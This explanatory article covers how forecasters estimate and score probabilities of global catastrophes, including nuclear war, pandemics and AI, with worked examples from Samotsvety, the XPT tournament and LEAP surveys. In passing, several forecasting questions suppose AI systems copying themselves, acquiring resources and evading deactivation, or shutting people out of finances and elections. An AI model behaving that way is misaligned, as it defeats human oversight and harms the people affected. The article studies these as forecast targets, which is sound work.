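# Human forecasters, AI tools and predictions of global catastrophe

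## Who forecasts global catastrophes, and how is a forecast scored?

A judgmental forecast is a probability that a person gives to a future event after weighing the evidence, such as a 3% chance that a nuclear weapon kills someone within the next year. Insurers and weather services can compute many of their probabilities from long records of similar events. No such record exists for a war between nuclear powers, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI), so estimates of those risks depend largely on judgment. Psychologists have studied who forecasts well since the 1980s. More recently, teams of experienced forecasters have started to forecast global catastrophes, and AI systems have started to make forecasts, both alone and with people.

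Forecasters insist on numbers because vague phrases can't be checked. *How should policymakers use forecasting* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026) reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the field, told a panel in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Numbers also show where people disagree. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Karger observed that people at hearings on AI or engineered pathogens assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how big they think it is.

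### Building a forecast

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. They adjust it for whatever is unusual about the present case, then adjust again as news comes in. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a training module that taught forecasters to consider several reference classes (sets of comparable past cases) before looking at the particulars. Of the behaviours measured, how often a person updated their forecast was the strongest single predictor of accuracy.

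A forecast from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine shows the steps. Between March 6 and 10, 2022, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records in public competitions, worked with a few outsiders to estimate the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They wanted to know whether people should leave London.

One member, Nuño Sempere, calculated a base rate with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance of it happening next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Sempere counted 69 years of Russian nuclear weapons without a nuclear exchange with NATO, which gives 1/71, or 1.4% a year and about 0.12% a month. Sempere then halved the monthly figure to 0.06%, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate. The group compared its view with an earlier estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodríguez,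 who put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange at 0.38% a year, or 0.03% a month. The group thought this was too high for peacetime, because governments had learned from close calls and had better ways to de-escalate, but it raised its own estimate because of the war. Its combined forecast was 0.067% for the month, about double Rodríguez's rate.

The rest of the estimate was a chain of conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Given a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, the group put the chance of a weapon hitting central London at 18%. They gave a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to get out beforehand, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. Multiplying the four numbers gives

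0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.000024,

or 24 in a million. For a person with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours, and the group did not recommend leaving.

The group's final figure of 24 in a million is less certain than it looks. The eight individual answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, and the group dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest. With those two included, the aggregate was 3.1 in a million. A nuclear expert who reviewed the work gave an estimate about ten times higher than the group's, partly because of a different assumption about who could evacuate in time.

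In October, after Russia had called up reservists and annexed Ukrainian territory, Samotsvety (2022) updated the forecast and divided the chain of events into different steps. Seven forecasters gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine, and a 14% chance that London would be a target if it did. The product is about 0.02%, compared with the March forecast of 0.012% for a strike on London.

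The 5.3% is an aggregate forecast, one probability computed from many. The seven answers were 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%, and their plain average is 8.2%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds gives 5.3%. To calculate this, each probability *p* is converted to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the five odds are multiplied together, and the fifth root of the product is converted back to a probability. Forecasters like this method for small probabilities because it treats 0.1% and 1% as far apart, whereas the difference between them barely changes an ordinary average.

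As a check, the forecasters also answered the London question directly. Their aggregate for October alone was 0.066%, more than three times the figure they got by multiplying their estimates for each step. With probabilities this small, how someone divides up a question can matter as much as the evidence. One forecaster noted that carefully built base rates were less useful in such a situation, and cited a rule of thumb from a public forecasting site that forecasts should never go below 5% when the outcome depends on one person's decision. Another recalled that superforecasters had misjudged the invasion by relying too heavily on certain base rates and underestimating Vladimir Putin's willingness to take risks.

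### What counts as a global catastrophe

Forecasters most often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive, usually within five years. Today that means more than 800 million deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated such risks for several months, used this threshold. Extinction is a separate and much rarer outcome, which the XPT defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000, according to Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI questions. Some writers prefer the broader term "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse would qualify even if millions survived.

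Other studies use a much lower threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage in an early book they edited on the subject, according to a review by Baum (2009). Even within the XPT, one question concerned an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of the people now alive, or roughly one-eightieth of the 10% threshold. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population, would far exceed the 10-million threshold but not reach the 10% one. A 5% forecast from one study and a 1% forecast from another may therefore refer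 to disasters of different sizes.

The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title defines global catastrophic risk without giving a number, referring only to events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization". That definition may be useful to an agency drawing up plans, but nobody could score a forecast on it, because two honest judges might disagree about whether the event had happened.

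### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters call a question resolved once its outcome is clear enough to score the forecasts on it. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigned a 40% chance to Bashar al-Assad losing the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Assad stayed, so the score was (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. If he had lost the presidency, it would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles these scores to 0.32 and 0.72. Published studies use both versions, so comparing their scores requires knowing which version each study used.

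The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Under either rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

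The rules part company over near-certainty. The table scores two imaginary forecasters, A and B, on the same three questions, using natural logarithms.

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's Brier | B's Brier | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire hold until June? | Yes | 60% | 95% | 0.160 | 0.003 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Will the government fall this year? | No | 30% | 5% | 0.090 | 0.003 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
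| Will the new virus reach ten countries? | Yes | 10% | 0.1% | 0.810 | 0.998 | −2.30 | −6.91 |
| Average | | | | 0.353 | 0.334 | −1.06 | −2.34 |

B does better than A on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic score, because of the virus question. A gave the virus's spread a probability a hundred times higher than B did, yet their Brier scores on that question are fairly close, because the Brier penalty for a single question can't exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty has no limit. If B had said 0.001%, the Brier score on that question would have risen by about 0.002, while the logarithmic score would have dropped to −11.5. A forecast of zero for something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Anyone who works with rare disasters has to decide how heavily to penalize that kind of mistake.

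Calibration describes a whole set of forecasts: events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time, events given 70% about 70% of the time. Judging it takes many resolved questions, and three are nowhere near enough. It is also not sufficient by itself. If a country has a coup once every twenty years, someone who says 5% every January will be well calibrated in the long run and will never single out a dangerous year. Tetlock therefore named a second property of good forecasting at the June panel, resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. (It has nothing to do with a question being resolved.)

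Some projects convert Brier scores to a scale that is easier to read. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasts, publishes an index on which a perfect forecaster would score 100 and a person who always answered 50% would score 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), which would convert a Brier score of 0.09 to 70.

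### Where superforecasters came from

Tetlock began studying predictions in the 1980s, struck by how much respected Cold War analysts disagreed on fundamentals. He collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Harford's summary, the specialists did barely better than random guessing.

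That study did not push its participants to do their best. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock had to promise the professionals anonymity to get their cooperation, and there were no public winners or losers. The study did find that "foxes", who were comfortable leaving a question open, outperformed "hedgehogs", who wanted it closed.

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events, from leadership changes to pandemics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers gave it more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, and it won by a wide margin every year. Mellers and colleagues credit its success to training, teamwork, the selection of talented forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts.

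At the end of each year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters in teams together and called them superforecasters. Their results did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky. Superforecasters also made fine distinctions that improved their forecasts, which became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%. On the whole, the best forecasters scored well on intelligence tests, knew more about politics, and looked for evidence against their own views.

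A superforecaster is someone who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. A domain expert is a specialist in the risk, such as a virologist or an arms-control analyst, whom a study recruits for knowledge rather than a forecasting record. Neither qualification establishes whose forecasts about the year 2100 are more reliable. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, to long horizons or to events unlike anything in the past.

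### The organisations

Five organizations produce much of the work on these questions, including the Forecasting Research Institute, Good Judgment and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock as chief scientist and Karger as research director, runs large studies of forecasting methods, including the XPT and ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament-winning team, sells forecasts by superforecasters and finds new ones through a public site, Good Judgment Open. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and it publishes the combined result. In 2022 it did not accept probabilities below 1%, which was a problem for forecasting catastrophes less likely than that.

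Samotsvety is the small team behind the London estimates. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, it came first in 2020 and 2021 in the forecasting competition CSET-Foretell, later called INFER. In the same document, twelve members list their Brier scores from Good Judgment Open, which are between 63% and 82% of the median on that site. Sempere later co-founded Sentinel, which employs Samotsvety forecasters to watch the news for early signs of a global catastrophe and publishes a newsletter with probabilities.

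The organisations that make these forecasts share some of their people. In 2023 Juan Cambeiro was a Samotsvety member, a Good Judgment superforecaster and an analyst for Metaculus. Molly Hickman, also of Samotsvety, worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and co-wrote the XPT's journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). When two of these organisations agree on a number, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no people in common.

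### Where AI comes in

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can contribute to forecasts in several ways. The most limited use is as a search tool that finds and summarises news reports or past cases, while a person does all the judging. A model serves as an AI assistant when a forecaster asks it for arguments, objections or its own probability before settling on one. An AI forecaster, usually a language model combined with search and other software, works without human help, and its probabilities are scored directly. A hybrid forecast is one to which people and AI both contribute, through consultation or by averaging their probabilities.

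An AI model could forecast very well alone and still do little for a person who ignores its advice when it is right and follows it when it is wrong. Most public scoreboards measure AI systems only as forecasters, not as advisers. Metaculus has run quarterly contests between AI bots and professional human forecasters (reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026*). ForecastBench ranks AI systems against superforecasters. In October 2026 Harford reported that the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench and the typical superforecaster 68.9, although the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems were answering different ones.

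## How can anyone test a forecast of something that has never happened?

The scores described so far come from comparing forecasts with what happened. Researchers can learn very little from that comparison for global catastrophes, because in most years none occurs, whether the risk is high or low. They have therefore looked for other ways to check such forecasts, or at least to give forecasters a reason to work hard on them.

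### Scoring rare events

Suppose a forecaster answers independent questions about possible disasters, each of which has a 1% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99ⁿ after *n* questions, which falls to 5% after about 300 questions. If each disaster has a 0.1% chance instead, the chance of no disasters in 300 questions is 74%. After only 50 questions, the chance of no disasters is 61% in the first case and 95% in the second, so seeing none hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. For events that kill a tenth of humanity, nobody has even 50 independent questions.

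The differences in score are also tiny. If the truth is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score gets worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% costs 0.01, more than a hundred times as much, although a tenfold error about a catastrophe matters far more. The logarithmic score does better here. The expected cost of saying 0.1% is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

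where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. That is about two-thirds of the cost of saying 60% instead of 70%.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gave a starker example from weather forecasting. An event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says zero and another says 1 in 400. The second forecast is a decent attempt at a small number, and the first rules out something that does happen, yet the first gets the better expected Brier score because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson wanted meteorologists to drop the Brier score and use the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as the logarithmic score. (Both rules reward honesty, so the dispute is about how to rank forecasts that are wrong.)

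The likelihood favours the second forecaster only if the event happens at least once in the sample, not in every sample, as Jewson also claimed. If the event is absent from the sample, as it always is for something that has never happened, a forecast of zero gets a perfect logarithmic score.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the need for many questions either. If 300 events each have a 1% chance of happening, three will happen on average, but there is about a 20% chance that at most one will. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% for every event would score better under both rules than one who correctly said 1%.

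Some scholars prefer a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they consider underestimating a much worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring but reject this extra penalty because it would give forecasters a reason to state numbers they don't believe. If officials only pay attention to risks above 1%, they argue, researchers should educate the officials rather than adjust the forecasts.

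Extinction is a special case because nobody would be left to score the forecast. People can score it only if humanity survives, so the lowest probability will always score best, and a forecaster who cared only about their score would give a probability of zero.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into independent groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can pay out within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

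Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may all settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, they can win only by doing it too and arriving at 500 million.

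This argument also assumes that people who work hard on a question expect others who do the same to reach the same answer. That is reasonable for oil prices but much less so for AI risk. In the XPT, four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, as Karger and colleagues reported in the tournament's journal paper.

The 2021 paper also contains a more formal model, in which each forecaster has an unbiased estimate of the truth and no prior opinion. A forecaster's best guess of everyone else's average is then their own estimate, so their best strategy is to report it honestly. The result is weaker if the forecasters start with a shared opinion. Someone who comes to believe that a risk is 5%, when the conventional figure is 1%, should expect the other group's median to be closer to 1%, and can earn more by moving their answer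 towards it.

Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to copy its optimism. A forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language also has a reason to ignore it if the others are unlikely to have seen it. Large teams make it less likely that the article is overlooked. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous and monitoring how the teams reason.

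In June 2021 they ran a randomised experiment with 1,284 people recruited online to test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. Participants predicted ten quantities for June 30, less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the real outcomes. A second group, the reciprocal scoring group, competed for the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group was told that the winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where a lower number means smaller errors, the median participant scored −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third. The superforecasters scored −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates instead of only the middle one, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly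 worse than the first group (−0.51 against −0.61).

So people forecast about as well when they are scored against other forecasters' predictions instead of actual outcomes, at least over four weeks and with plenty of recent data. The superforecasters were good at these questions, so anyone trying to match them was in effect trying to match the truth. Nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are about the year 2100, and the experiment can't settle that.

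The researchers then used the method to forecast how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save, a question that no outcome could ever resolve. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then assuming the government immediately adopted one of 11 policies or one of two packages. Immediate adoption matters because an ordinary conditional forecast can mislead. A forecaster might expect more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if they believed that masks save lives, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is already severe.

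The teams' answers converged, and the authors considered the resulting policy recommendations sound even in hindsight. But Karger and colleagues concede in the 2022 report that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They call such measures a "silver standard", compared with the gold standard of real outcomes.

Comparing forecasters with their peers may be more useful for finding talent. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that accuracy is a noisy measure of skill because even a very good forecaster can be unlucky with outcomes. For tournaments whose questions won't resolve for years, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend peer comparisons and measures of how people behave while forecasting.

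### When a vote share becomes a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a related method in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that began in 2025. An early survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Since no official body will announce which of these happened, the institute asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality. The first report presented the average answers as probabilities, and the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

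*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a 2025 forum post, objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. An election model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. The post also gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance could sensibly answer 100%.

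The expected share can also be higher than the probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel will choose that scenario if it happens and 10% will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 24%. The expected share is certain to equal the probability only if every panellist will choose the right scenario.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the question, saying that a panel vote gives the institute an outcome it can reward people for predicting. The same author agreed that the report should have made clear that respondents were picking the best match out of three scenarios. Even the slow scenario had household robots loading dishwashers.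 The correction couldn't fix the answers already given. Some respondents may have misread the question and given the probability of rapid progress, and there is no way to tell how many.

### Looking for earlier evidence

Forecasters can also avoid waiting until 2100 by asking about nearer events that would change their long-run forecast, but these events are hard to choose. In the 2022 report, Karger and colleagues argue that the best questions lie between two extremes, which they illustrate with examples. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the danger of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that forecasters will almost certainly learn nothing by asking about it. Deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, but would barely change the risk.

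In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method for finding questions whose answers would change a long-run forecast, in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction, named events that would shift it substantially, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of those answers, with one branch for each event happening and another for it not happening. The researchers told interviewees that an event should have at least a 10% chance of happening, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose suggestion led to a top-ranked question.

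The interviews produced 75 questions. It took a lot of drafting to turn a worry into a question that can be resolved. One question is about whether AI systems will start shutting people out of ordinary life. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

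The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. The calculation weights each possible change by how likely it is. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example from another of the institute's projects. A group sceptical about AI risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They saw about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction to 1%.

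The sceptics' two possible future estimates have to average out to their present one. If the evaluator reaches no such conclusion, their estimate should therefore fall slightly, to

(0.001 − 0.01 × 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.00091, or 0.091%.

The size of each change comes from the same formula as the expected logarithmic cost above. Going from 0.1% to 1% counts as 0.014 nats, and going from 0.1% to 0.091% as about 0.000004 nats. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

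0.01 × 0.0141 + 0.99 × 0.0000043 ≈ 0.000145 nats.

To put that number in context, McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of learning the final answer for certain. For someone whose forecast is 0.1%, that value is −0.001 × ln(0.001) − 0.999 × ln(0.999), or about 0.0079 nats, so the evaluator question is worth 1.8% of the maximum. If the sceptics had thought the finding 5% likely instead of 1%, and would still have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% on seeing it, the question would have been worth 10.5%.

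Eight superforecasters gave the probabilities needed to rate 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, another forecasting site. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest-rated question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, averaged 6.3% of the maximum rating, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

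This evidence is promising but thin. With a sample of only eight people, a single enthusiastic rating could put a question near the top. The comparison also somewhat favored the questions drawn from the interviews, because the platform questions were chosen for their popularity and hadn't been written to shed light on extinction. The first round of filtering may have discarded good questions. As a check, the researchers kept two from the bottom half, and a separate group of experts later rated one of them, about AI systems making purchases by themselves, second among the questions resolving by 2030.

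Value of information measures only how much people expect to change their minds. They may not do so when the time comes, and the institute has suggested checking as questions start to resolve in 2030. Even if everyone updates as promised, large disagreements could remain. In the project with the AI sceptics, the other side put the risk at about 25%, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best short-term question could be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

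Conditional forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for any outcome. An inconsistency shows that at least one of a person's numbers is wrong, though consistent numbers may all be wrong too. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and says that extinction would then have a 5% chance, their overall estimate of extinction can't be below 0.5%. The survey software asked people to revise answers that broke this rule. Similarly, a war somewhere in the world can't be less likely than a war in one particular region.

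### How the question changes the answer

All these methods assume that people can put a number on a very small probability, and there is good reason to doubt it. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. When asked for a percentage, they put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%, and the chance of extinction from any cause at 5%. The researchers then went back to them with a list of unlikely events and their actual probabilities, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median answers fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The new AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

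The lower numbers are not necessarily people's real beliefs. When the institute repeated the exercise without the least likely events on the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been using it to say "very unlikely". People can use percentages in the same way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about whether AI would cause human extinction and, when pressed for a number, suggested about 15%.

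The size of the effect surprised the institute's staff. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one employee suggested it was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had thought-out views and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. That is plausible, but when Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the two formats on either group. Even if the effect were a thousand times weaker, it would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

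Psychologists have known for decades that people's estimates of small probabilities are unstable. People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks about it, and then to overestimate its probability, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. A survey about extinction could therefore inflate estimates of the risk just by raising the subject. In the same piece, the institute set out plans to find better ways of asking.

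To find out which question format works best, researchers can try several on small risks that are already known, such as an American's chance of dying from lightning or a bee sting, and compare the answers with mortality statistics. Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher, was leading a large experiment on low-probability questions when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats gave more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up. Even a clear result would not show whether the same format works for extinction, because there are no statistics to compare those answers with.

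In the 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose that researchers sometimes fix the probability and ask for the quantity, such as the death toll that a forecaster thinks has a 1% chance of being exceeded. This avoids forcing people to choose among ready-made answers. They also suggest breaking an unlikely outcome into a chain of likelier steps, so that people work with very small probabilities less often. However, the London forecasts showed that the choice of steps can change the result.

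At the very least, the answer scale must distinguish between very small probabilities. A form with no options between 0% and 1% records a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in 2 million as the same answer. Rounding makes superforecasters' predictions less accurate even on ordinary questions. Jeffrey Friedman, who studied this effect with Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs its own forecasts of mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

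## How likely do skilled forecasters think a global catastrophe is?

In the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction by 2100, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Later studies asked different people about different events and got answers from well under 1% to 70%. Much of that range comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. Definitions don't explain the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about AI, which months of discussion have barely reduced.

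### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but lists answers from 88 superforecasters to the main AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.) The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, and people who study existential risk in general.

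Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. They used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. On nuclear weapons, the medians among 13 specialists were 8% for a catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction, and the superforecasters' medians were 4% and 0.074%.

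The organisers left catastrophic pandemics out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They asked about these pandemics in a survey afterwards, with no discussion between participants. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 and 0.8% from an engineered one. The median estimate for extinction was higher for engineered pathogens (0.01%) than for natural ones (0.0018%).

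Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely forecasters think a catastrophe is to cause extinction. The result is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons among superforecasters, and 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons among the specialists. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary on the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that the AI figures are higher because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, but an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors.

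### Nuclear weapons

The teams in the XPT could not agree on a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. Most forecasters counted zero cases, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years, or between 1.3% and 2.6% a year.

Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 3/*n*. For 77 years without a catastrophe, the limit is 3.9% a year. This excludes very little, because a yearly risk that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely.

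Forecasters also argued over close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some listed the known incidents and estimated how likely each had been to end in war. But every step relies on judgment, and governments may still be keeping other incidents secret.

Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if soot from burning cities filled the upper atmosphere. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. This may explain why superforecasters and nuclear experts were closer on war than on extinction. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a single nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%, although only four of those experts answered. The two groups' estimates of the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 differed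 by a factor of seven.

In 2024 Williams and colleagues asked a larger group of specialists for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. A sample of the US public gave 10%. The experts all had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys.

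The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO at 5%, but thought it would triple the risk. The experts also thought that six policies together could halve the risk. The two most popular were a secure communications network linking all nuclear-armed states and national reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch. The experts gave each only a 15% chance of adoption.

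An event that kills 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity, but the superforecasters' estimates from the two studies imply the opposite. Williams and colleagues convert the XPT superforecasters' median for the larger catastrophe by 2050 to about 0.063% a year. That is 1.3% over the 21 years to 2045, higher than the 1% that superforecasters gave in 2024 for an event that kills 10 million. The studies took place two years apart and may have involved different people, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But the mismatch shows that a difference of less than a percentage point between two such studies doesn't mean much.

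### AI forecasts in 2026

The ninth survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered global catastrophe. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists considered two of the scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

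Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Panellists with otherwise very different views agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

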